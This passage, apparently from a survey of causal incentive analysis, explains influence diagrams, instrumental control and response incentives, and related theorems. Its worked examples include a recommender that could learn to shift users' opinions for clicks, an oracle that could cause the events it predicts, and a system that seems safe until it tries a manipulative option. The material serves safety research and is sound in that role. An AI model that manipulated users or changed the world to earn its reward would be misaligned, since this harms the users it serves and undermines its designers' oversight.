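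Mechanism nodes can also expose an ambiguity in an ordinary CID. The 2021 paper considers a system that chooses posts for a user and might learn to change her opinions so that she clicks more. It proposes rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of her original opinions, instead of her actual clicks, and concludes from the diagram that the system would then have no incentive to influence her opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the click predictions come from. If they come from past data on users who had already reacted to recommended posts, a change in how people react would change the predictions, and through them the policy. The mechanism graph then has a path from the way opinions change to the policy, although the ordinary diagram is the same whether or not the predictions come from such data.

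The 2021 paper partly anticipated this by requiring that the predictions describe the original user and exclude the effects of earlier posts. But the requirement is in the text, so someone who looks only at the diagram will miss it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the incentives they infer from an ordinary CID only if no mechanism node except a decision's has an incoming arrow.

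### Revisions in 2024

Hammond and colleagues treated interventions as visible either to every decision maker or to none. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) relaxes this to allow any combination. A mixture can arise even with one system. Suppose the designers retrain the calorie system after the firmware bug, and every user then becomes active. The policy has adapted to the bug but not to the change in users, and average fitness is 9.40.

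*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a more basic objection, that the result of Kenton and colleagues' algorithm depends on whether variables are labelled as mechanisms. The algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example but none in essentially the same causal model without the labels. The paper therefore drops the labels and defines goal-directedness in ordinary causal networks, as a matter of degree.

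The objection is right that the arrows alone do not determine the labels. For a trained system, though, the labels need not be arbitrary, because a change comes either before or after training ends. An analyst who drops the labels needs another way to track this timing to tell whether the firmware bug leaves the calorie system at 3.62 or at 7.58.

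## Why claims about incentives need interventions

A designer might ask whether a recommender system gains by changing its users' opinions, which is a question about incentives. An ordinary influence diagram is enough to find the system's best policy, but not to answer this question, because its arrows between chance nodes need not follow causes. A small example with made-up numbers shows this.

### One recommender, two diagrams

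The system shows each user one of two posts about a product, a or b. Its utility is 1 if the user clicks a link under the post and 0 if she doesn't. Her opinion of the product is favourable with probability 0.2 if she saw a and 0.8 if she saw b. She clicks with probability 0.9 if her opinion is favourable and 0.1 if it isn't. The expected clicks per user are

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for post a

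0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for post b

so the best policy is to show b. The arrows run from the post to opinion and from opinion to the click. Call this the opinion-first diagram.

Now suppose instead that users click because post b has the better headline, and that what they read behind the link shapes their opinion. In this click-first diagram, the arrows run from the post to the click, from the click to opinion, and from the post to opinion. Arc reversal supplies the tables:

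| | Post a | Post b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a click | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Favourable opinion, given a click | 0.692 | 0.973 |
| Favourable opinion, given no click | 0.027 | 0.308 |

The probability that a user who saw b both clicks and has a favourable opinion is 0.74 × 0.973 = 0.72 in this diagram and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in the other. The probabilities of the remaining combinations also match. The system observes nothing before it chooses, so a policy is the share of users who see b, and two diagrams that give the same probabilities for each post also give the same probabilities under every policy. Even a randomised trial of the two posts could not distinguish the diagrams by counting opinions and clicks.

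The two diagrams make different predictions when someone intervenes on opinion. Suppose the system shows b, but each user keeps the opinion she would have had after seeing a. The click rate falls to 0.26 in the opinion-first diagram, where clicks depend only on opinion, but stays the same in the click-first diagram, where opinion has no effect on clicks.

| Expected clicks | Opinion-first | Click-first |
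| --- | --- | --- |
| Show a | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Show b | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Show b, opinion held at its value under a | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Best result if the system could also set opinion | 0.90 | 0.74 |

In the opinion-first diagram, the whole advantage of b, 0.48 clicks per user, comes through opinion. In the click-first diagram, none of it does.

A purely probabilistic diagram contains a distribution for each policy and a utility for each outcome. These are the same for both versions of the recommender, so any number calculated from them must also be the same. The loss from holding opinion fixed is 0.48 in one version and 0 in the other, so it can't be calculated from such a diagram. More records of the same kind would not help, because both versions fit them equally well.

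Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that most types of incentive are impossible to infer without a causal model. They cite a result by Miller and others for some types and list extending it to the rest as future work. They explain that observing a variable differs from setting it because information can flow in both directions along a causal arrow, but influence flows only forward.

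### What each concept requires

Four concepts of incentive recur in this literature, and they need different amounts of causal knowledge:

| Concept | Holds for a variable X if | Needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | seeing X before choosing would raise the best expected utility | probabilities |
| Value of control | being able to choose how X behaves would raise the best expected utility | interventions |
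| Response incentive | under every best policy, some change to X would change the decision in some case | counterfactuals |
| Instrumental control incentive | under every best policy, the decision's effect through X makes a difference to expected utility | nested counterfactuals |

Calculating the value of information requires only probabilities, because observing X changes the observer's beliefs but not the world. In the calorie example from the previous section, suppose the system could also learn whether a user's gym clothes are dirty, which is true of 80% of active users and 10% of the others, whatever the tracker shows. The best policy then recommends a high intake only if the step count is high and the clothes are dirty, and average fitness rises from 7.58 to 8.01. This gain of 0.43 is the same whichever way the arrow between activity and clothes points.

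**Value of control** needs interventions for the same reason that the value of removing the physician's pathological state does. Dirtying users' clothes is worth nothing, but an analyst who treated an arrow from clothes to activity as causal would predict that 77% of users become active and average fitness rises to 8.81.

Like the demand forecast in the inventory example, the step count is worth controlling only because of the information it carries. A tracker that never made mistakes would raise average fitness to 8.60. Everitt and colleagues (2019) distinguish this motive from the motive for controlling physical activity, which affects fitness directly.

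These two concepts do little to predict what a system will try to do. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if the program cannot make that happen. Likewise, a pilot would benefit from knowing the plane's altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair. The paper introduced the response incentive and the control incentive, later renamed the instrumental control incentive, to cover only what the decision maker can respond to or affect.

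In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. She knows how many graduate students are in the class, which affects attendance, so she has a response incentive on that number. She has no response incentive on the reviews of her latest paper, because they are useless for this decision even though she knows them. She also has none on illness among the students, which would be useful to know about, because she can't learn of it in time.

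**Response incentives** need counterfactuals because they compare the decision in a particular case with the decision in the same case after a change to X. Frequencies alone may not show whether the decision would change. Suppose a system earns a reward for repeating the digit, 0 or 1, that it sees on a display. Upstream is a switch with two positions, and the display shows each digit half the time in either position. The switch may be disconnected, or flipping it may change whatever digit would have appeared to the other one. An experimenter who sets the switch sees the same frequencies whether or not it is connected, but the system's answers respond to the switch only if it is.

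Counterfactual fairness makes the same kind of comparison. It requires that a decision not respond to an attribute such as race or gender, so a response incentive on gender is a warning sign. The 2019 paper discusses admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate because women applied to more competitive departments. It describes two hypothetical universities that see only the department each applicant chose. One uses this choice to fill its departments evenly, and the other uses it as a stand-in for gender to skew the student body. Gender affects the choice of department, so both diagrams permit a response incentive on gender. But knowing an applicant's gender would be valuable only to the university that wants to discriminate.

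**Instrumental control incentives** need a nested counterfactual, in which the decision has two values at once. Write U for the utility, X_d for the value X would take if the decision were d, and U_{X_d} for the utility when X takes that value while everything else follows the actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible state of the decision maker's information, pa, and some alternative decision d, such that

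E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

*Incentives from a causal perspective* describes this as giving the system two copies of its decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts in every other way. If changing the copy that acts through X changes expected utility, X has the incentive. For the recommender, setting the copy that shapes opinion to a and the other to b gives the third row of the table of clicks.

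In 2021 Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. The path is necessary because without it, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect utility. To prove that the path is sufficient, they construct functions that produce the incentive on any graph with such a path. The lecturer's graph has a path through attendance but none through illness. The opinion-first diagram has a path through opinion, and the click-first diagram doesn't.

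The 2019 paper's question-answering system shows why a control incentive depends on what the system is able to influence as well as what would benefit it. The system earns a reward if its answer is correct. If people trust it, predicting that a company will go bankrupt may scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy, so the system can earn its reward by changing the world to fit the answer. Stuart Armstrong's proposed fix, the counterfactual oracle, uses a coin toss to decide whether people read the answer. The system is rewarded for accuracy if nobody reads it, and otherwise the reward is always 0. When nobody reads the answer, controlling the world would still be valuable, but no path runs from the answer to the world. When people do read it, the answer can affect the world but not the reward. The instrumental control incentive is therefore gone in both cases.

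### Causal meaning only downstream of the decision

Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 condition requires that once a node's parents are fixed, the decision can't change the node. It doesn't constrain the other arrows. The click-first diagram meets this condition even if opinion drives clicks, because opinion and the click both have the post as a parent. Fixing their parents fixes the post, which leaves the system no way to change either.

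Appendix A of the 2021 paper illustrates this with two diagrams of one situation. A decision D is 0 or 1, X copies it, and the utility U is X + D. Since X always equals D, a second diagram can omit the arrow from X to U and set U = 2D. Both diagrams meet the 1994 condition, and in both the best choice is D = 1, with a utility of 2. If D is 1 but X is held at 0, the value it would have under D = 0, the utility is 1 in the first diagram and 2 in the second, so only the first has an instrumental control incentive on X.

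The paper says that the two diagrams also differ in value of control. This is true of the graphs, because only one has a path from X to U. But with these functions and X limited to 0 and 1, control over X adds nothing in either diagram, since the best decision already makes X equal to 1. If X could be set to 2, the best utility would be 3 with U = X + D and still 2 with U = 2D.

In the appendix's other example, the decision D affects neither X nor Y, so the 1994 condition doesn't determine which way the arrow between them points. X and Y always have the same value, 0 or 1, and the utility is again X + D. In one diagram Y is random and X copies it, and in the other X is random and Y copies it. If the random variable is a fair coin, the best expected utility is 1.5. Setting Y to 1 raises it to 2 if X copies Y, but leaves it at 1.5 if Y copies X. The direction of the arrow also determines whether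 a system that sees X would respond to a change in Y.

Heckerman and Shachter's remedy of adding a decision that sets the variable in question would expose both mistakes. If someone can set X separately from D, the diagram with U = 2D fails their condition, because utility then depends on a decision that the diagram doesn't connect to it.

### Predicting the policy without causes

Predicting what the recommender will do does not require knowing causes. Both diagrams predict that it will show b, and a company that only wants clicks needs nothing more. This is why decision analysts could reverse arrows for decades without giving bad advice.

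The two versions no longer make the same predictions when the system's options change. Suppose the system discovers a notification that makes every user's opinion favourable but annoys some users, which reduces clicks by 0.05 per user. If opinion drives clicks, the system gets 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 clicks per user by using the notification, so it will use it. If clicks drive opinion, it gets 0.74 − 0.05 = 0.69, so it won't.

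The objector can answer that the company could test the notification, add it to the diagram as a third option and return to a purely probabilistic analysis. That works for any option someone has thought of and is willing to try on users. The causal diagram gives an answer before the trial, which is most useful for options the designers don't want the system to discover, since they have no list of those and don't want to test them.

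### Side effects can do as much harm

A more serious objection is that users may not care why a system changes their opinions. In both versions of the recommender, showing b instead of a raises the share of favourable opinions from 20% to 80%. If that is harmful, it is equally harmful in the click-first version, where opinion has no instrumental control incentive.

Removing the incentive may therefore leave the harm in place. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes training a system only on the effect of its actions that doesn't pass through delicate parts of the world, such as a user's opinions. For the opinion-first recommender, with post a as the baseline, this objective gives b a score of 0.26, the same as a. The system then has no reason to prefer b or to avoid it. If b also had a prettier picture that added 0.05 clicks whatever the user's opinion, its score would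 be 0.31. The system would show b to everyone, and 80% of users would end up with a favourable opinion, as before.

*Counterfactual control incentives*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point about the 2021 paper's redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks. The diagram still has an arrow from the posts to the user's later opinion, and the discussion takes this as a warning that the system may influence opinion as a side effect. It describes the redesign as a kind of short-sightedness that makes the system manipulate opinion less than would be best for getting actual clicks.

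The two questions need separate measures. The total effect of the post on opinion, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, measures the possible harm. It needs no nested counterfactual, and a randomised trial can estimate it. Researchers have since defined an "impact incentive", which covers influence on a variable whether that influence helps the system or is only a side effect. The instrumental control incentive predicts what happens as the system improves. If opinion drives clicks, a better system will find stronger ways to change opinions, as with the notification. If it doesn't, a better system gains nothing by finding them, although it may still change opinions by accident. A designer who finds an incentive should change the objective, while one who finds only a side effect may do better to restrict the posts.

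A finding of "no incentive" can also mislead about behaviour when several parts of a system are learning. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of actor-critic systems, which are common in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions to get high scores from the critic, and the critic learns to predict the reward from each action. In a diagram that includes only the actor's decision, the actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path leads from the action through the state of the world to that score. But the scores track the rewards, so the actor learns to choose actions as though it were trying to control the world.

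### Counterfactuals that no experiment can check

Dawid's doubts about quantities that cannot be learned from any data also apply to nested counterfactuals. Nobody can show a user post b and give her the opinion she herself would have had after post a.

For the opinion-first recommender, two ordinary experiments can stand in for the impossible one. With do() for an intervention, the formula is

E[U_{O_a}] = Σ_o Pr(O = o | do(a)) × Pr(click | do(b), do(O = o)),

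where O is the user's opinion. A trial of post a gives the first factor. A trial that shows b and sets opinion directly, if anyone could run it, would give the second. The result is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, as before. The formula depends on the assumption in the 2021 paper that the random influences on different variables are independent, which experiments can test only in part.

In other diagrams no set of experiments is enough, even with that assumption. Suppose each user prefers sport or music, the site stores a profile recording her taste, and she clicks if the profile matches her taste. Whichever post users see, half of them prefer sport. The posts may change nobody's taste, or they may change everyone's, so that each user who would prefer sport after post a would prefer music after post b, and vice versa. Every experiment that sets the post, the taste or the profile gives the same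 frequencies in both cases, and without intervention every user clicks in both.

If the system shows b while the profile stays as it would have been under a, users whose tastes are fixed all still click, but users whose tastes flip have a profile that never matches, so none of them click. There is an instrumental control incentive on the profile only if tastes flip. The incentive exists even though the system gains nothing by choosing one post over the other, because the definition counts any difference that runs through X.

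To replace the nested counterfactual with something an experiment can measure, an analyst could give each user a profile drawn at random from those that post a produces. Half the profiles would then be wrong in both cases, so clicks would fall to 0.5 and the analyst would find an effect even where the posts change nobody.

Another definition, which *Incentives from a causal perspective* credits to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, depends on whether the system would choose differently if its decision had no influence on X. It leads to the same condition on the graph, and designers can sometimes test whether a system meets it. For example, they could retrain the recommender on simulated users whose opinions don't react to posts and see whether it still chooses b.

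The strongest reply is that designers mostly want to rule incentives out, which doesn't require measuring any counterfactual. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, there is no instrumental control incentive on X, whatever the functions are. The diagram with the profile does have such a path, so the criterion correctly leaves open whether there is an incentive.

A missing arrow is a claim about individual cases. A trial can refute it but not prove it, because a variable can respond to a decision in individual cases while its overall frequencies stay the same. For software, designers can rerun the program with the same random numbers and a different post, then compare the stored profiles one by one. But they cannot do this with a user's taste, so for that part of the diagram they can report only a range, which in this example runs from no lost clicks to the loss of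 every click.

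## Where the causal arrows come from and what happens when they are wrong

An analyst who wants to rule out an incentive has to draw the diagram first, and she needs a reason for every arrow she draws or leaves out. These reasons can come from the system's design, from experiments, or from records combined with assumptions.

### Support for the arrows

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues pointed out that many arrows follow directly from design choices. The designers of the calorie system chose its inputs and its objective, so they know the arrows these create, but they lack that kind of knowledge about the arrows that run through the user. Even inside the software, a diagram can wrongly omit an arrow, as the *Super Mario World* demonstration showed.

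An experiment can show whether some of the arrows that involve people are correct. The recommender in the previous section had two diagrams that fit the same records, one in which opinions drive clicks and one in which clicks drive opinions. The company could remove the link from post b and show the post to a random group of users. If opinions drive clicks, 80% of the group will still form a favourable opinion, compared with only 31% if clicks drive opinions. The test assumes that removing the link affects opinions only by preventing clicks, and not, for example, by annoying people.

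Records alone can't show which way an arrow between two variables points. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that researchers need either interventions or extra assumptions about how the data arise. With three variables, fairly weak assumptions can be enough. In the coins and bell example, the two coins are independent overall, but each is related to the bell. If there are no hidden common causes and the independence is not a coincidence, the arrows must run from the coins to the bell.

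Records from a second setting can also help determine which way an arrow points. Suppose something raises the frequency of disease D in the physician's example from 10% to 30% in one hospital, and the analyst knows that it directly affects only D. If the disease causes the pathological state P, the frequency of P will rise from 21.5% to 34.5%. If P causes the disease, the frequency of P will stay at 21.5%.

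An analyst who still can't decide between diagrams can check each one, as Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019. For the recommender, one diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on opinion and the other doesn't, so a cautious designer should assume the incentive may exist.

### What the graph leaves out

The 2021 paper lists three limits of the method. The analyst must know the causal relationships, the graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and causal diagrams "struggle to express dynamically changing causal relationships". As an example of the second limit, the effect through opinion in the opinion-first diagram is 0.48 clicks per user, but the graph would be the same if it were 0.001.

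One variable can determine whether another has any effect. If users can switch off personalised posts, for example, the system's choice affects the opinions of only some users, but a single graph has to include the arrow for everyone. The 2019 paper recommends decision trees or game trees for such cases because their branches can differ, although they take up more space.

### Left-out and coarse variables

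An analyst can leave out a variable that only passes on an effect. If she drops opinion from the chain post → opinion → click and draws an arrow from post to click, the diagram is still correct, but she can't use it to answer questions about opinion.

Leaving out a common cause can make the diagram wrong about the variables that remain. Suppose posts affect users' moods, and mood affects both opinions and clicks, but opinions do not affect clicks. Suppose also that 20% of users are excited after post a and 80% after post b. Excited users have a 0.9 probability of a favourable opinion and, independently, a 0.9 probability of clicking. For calm users, both probabilities are 0.1.

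An analyst who leaves out mood will find that users with favourable opinions click more often, whichever post they saw. If she draws an arrow from opinion to click to account for this, she also needs one from the post to the click. Her diagram fits the records perfectly, but it gives the wrong answer about what would happen if opinions stayed the same:

| Expected clicks | Diagram with mood | Diagram without mood |
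| --- | --- | --- |
| Show b | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Show b, opinion held at its value under a | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Show b, mood held at its value under a | 0.26 | no answer |

Her diagram attributes more than half of post b's advantage to opinion, but all of it comes from mood, which has no node in the diagram. A designer who relied on the diagram might protect users' opinions while the system learned to excite the users. The 2021 model assumes that the random influences on different nodes are independent, which holds only if the diagram includes every common cause of two nodes.

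A diagram with coarse variables can allow an incentive that a finer diagram would rule out. The 2021 redesign rewards predicted clicks, and its diagram has separate nodes for the user's original opinions, on which the prediction model is based, and her opinions after she has seen the posts. No path runs from the posts through either node to the reward. If an analyst merges the two nodes into one called "opinions", a path runs from the posts through opinions and the model to the reward, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive. If the system also reads the model before choosing posts, the merged diagram contains a cycle and isn't a valid influence diagram.

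### What robust behaviour reveals

An analyst can also ask whether the system itself has learned the right causes. Richens and Everitt argue that a system that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. They consider changes to the values of individual variables, such as setting a variable to a constant or swapping its two values, and random mixtures of these changes. The system is told which change has happened and has to choose well without retraining.

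The physician's choices can reveal which way she thinks the causal arrow runs. Suppose she can't see the symptom, and she learns that an outside change has given both the disease and P to a share r of her patients and removed P from the rest. Treating a patient with both gains 10 units of utility. Among the other patients, treatment loses 4.7 units on average if the disease causes P, because 10% of them still have the disease. If P causes the disease, only 2.5% of them have it, and treatment loses 5.7. She should therefore start treating everyone when r passes 0.32 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. An observer who knows her utilities can tell which case she believes from the value of r at which she switches.

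The proof applies this idea to whole diagrams. An observer who knows the utility function and the best policy for every mixture of shifts can recover the graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect utility. If the policies fall slightly short of optimal, the recovered graph may miss weak causal links, and the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt tested this on 1,000 randomly generated simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

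The theorem has these assumptions:

- The diagram includes every common cause of its variables.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The system does well under every shift of this kind, including shifts in variables it can't observe.
- The decision affects utility directly and does not affect any variable that influences utility.

It also allows rare exceptions. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of the utility and not its average, no choice will reveal that variable.

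The last assumption on the list excludes the problems in the previous section. If the decision affects no variable on the way to utility, no chance node can have an instrumental control incentive. The theorem therefore covers the physician and the calorie system, but not a recommender that changes opinions. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such cases, because they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

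They describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This does not imply that the system stores a graph or uses one to reason, because a huge lookup table with the right policy for every shift would also meet the theorem's conditions.

### Learning from goals that take many steps

Later work covers systems whose actions change the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can pursue many different goals, including goals that take many steps. It shows that an observer can work out from such an agent's choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

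Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. An observer lets it choose between two goals, having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes or having it open more than k times. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k reaches about 70, so the observer can estimate the probability from the switching point. By the theorem, if the robot succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on all goals with up to 101 steps, the observer's estimate will be within 0.07 of the true value.

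The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and chooses without randomness. It also assumes that there are finitely many states, that each can be reached from any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. Richens and colleagues prove that one can recover nothing useful about the probabilities from agents that are only good at goals to be met in the next step.

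*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes two of these conditions by letting the agent randomize its choices and requiring it to do well only on average over a set of test goals. The argument depends on how much a bad choice lowers the success rate. If one goal would succeed 70% of the time and the other 30%, an agent that falls 5% short of the best success rate can pick the worse goal at most 8.75% of the time, so its choices still carry information about the probabilities.

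Nayebi also describes the limits of this kind of model. It gives the probability of the next state after each action, but in general it can't show how variables within the same state cause one another. The two diagrams of the recommender, for example, give the same probabilities of opinions and clicks for each post. Reading the probabilities as causal at all requires assuming that choosing an action amounts to intervening on it. Even a perfect model of this kind doesn't generally determine what two different actions would have done in the same case. Instrumental control incentives are about such counterfactuals.

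If the agent sees only part of the state, Nayebi finds that good performance does not determine the hidden process without further assumptions. He does prove that the agent must remember enough to distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims that the 2025 result extends to hidden states and randomness.

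### Behaviour in one setting and in another

An observer usually sees a system in only one setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much this reveals about its choices in other settings. They assume that the system acts as if it maximised expected utility in some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. They call such a system "grounded". They also assume that the observer sees the effects of every decision in that environment, including the utility.

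In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It trains on patients whose blood pressure varies, and then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models agree on everything in training but disagree about the new patients:

| Probability of a good outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
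| Training, treatment A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Training, treatment B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Blood pressure fixed, treatment A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Blood pressure fixed, treatment B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A system with Model 1 would keep choosing A, while one with Model 2 would switch to B. A system's training behaviour does not show which it will do.

Bellot and colleagues calculate that, across all models that fit the training data, the advantage of A over B for the new patients lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The width of this range, 1.2, is twice the proportion of patients whose blood pressure the second drug would change, which is 0.6. If the drug changed the blood pressure of only 10% of patients, the range would be 0.2 wide, and the observer could often rule out one of the treatments. If she knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, she can't rule out either treatment.

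Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's model may differ from the training environment by up to 0.1 in total probability, the range is −0.55 to 0.88. If the system pursues a proxy that agrees with the intended outcome in at least 90% of cases where that outcome is good, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. Observing the system in more settings narrows the range. This fits with Richens and Everitt's result, in which the observer knows the system's policy under every shift.

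Training behaviour is even less informative about counterfactual fairness. Bellot and colleagues prove that it can never show whether the system's own model treats a decision as fair to an individual, because in models that fit the data equally well, changing a sensitive attribute such as race could have a large effect or none.

### When the designer and the system have different models

The designer's diagram is meant to describe the world, but the system acts on what it learned in training. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on reality. They pointed to networks of influence diagrams, an extension by Gal and Pfeffer that can represent those beliefs separately from reality.

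The recommender shows why this matters. Suppose it trained only on posts a and b, so either diagram would lead it to show b. It then gains the option of sending the notification from the previous section, which makes every opinion favourable but costs 0.05 clicks per user. What it does depends on its own model, while the result depends on the world:

| In the world | In the system's model | Sends the notification? | Clicks its model predicts | Actual clicks |
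| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinions drive clicks | Opinions drive clicks | yes | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Opinions drive clicks | Clicks drive opinions | no | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Clicks drive opinions | Opinions drive clicks | yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Clicks drive opinions | Clicks drive opinions | no | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A designer who correctly believes that clicks drive opinions would conclude that the system has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. But if the system's model has opinions driving clicks, it will still try to change opinions.

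Further training would correct this mistake, since the system would get 0.69 clicks instead of the predicted 0.85. It might not correct the opposite mistake, because a system whose model wrongly has clicks driving opinions never sends the notification and so gets no evidence that it would work. Such a system might appear safe for a long time and then change its behaviour after trying the notification at random. The designer's diagram is therefore a better guide to where continued training leads than to what a system will do at first in a new setting.

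### When the policy isn't optimal

Response and instrumental control incentives concern what every optimal policy does, but training may not produce an optimal policy. How much this matters depends on the size of the incentive. If post b is worth 0.48 clicks more than post a, a recommender within 0.05 clicks of the best must show b to at least about 90% of users. If b is worth only 0.03 more, the recommender could show a to everyone and still meet that limit. The graph doesn't contain these numbers, so it can't be used to tell how much a suboptimal policy might differ from an optimal one.

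The absence of an instrumental control incentive is more robust, because if no path runs from the decision through X to utility, the decision can't affect utility through X under any policy.

The absence of a response incentive offers less protection. In the 2021 paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects her grades, while gender affects neither. There can be a response incentive on race even though race is not an input to the predictor, and removing the school from the inputs would remove that incentive. There is no response incentive on gender, but this means only that *some* optimal policy ignores gender. A predictor trained on a small sample in which women happened to get higher grades could still favour women. The designers can check for this by changing the gender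 in each application and seeing whether the prediction changes.
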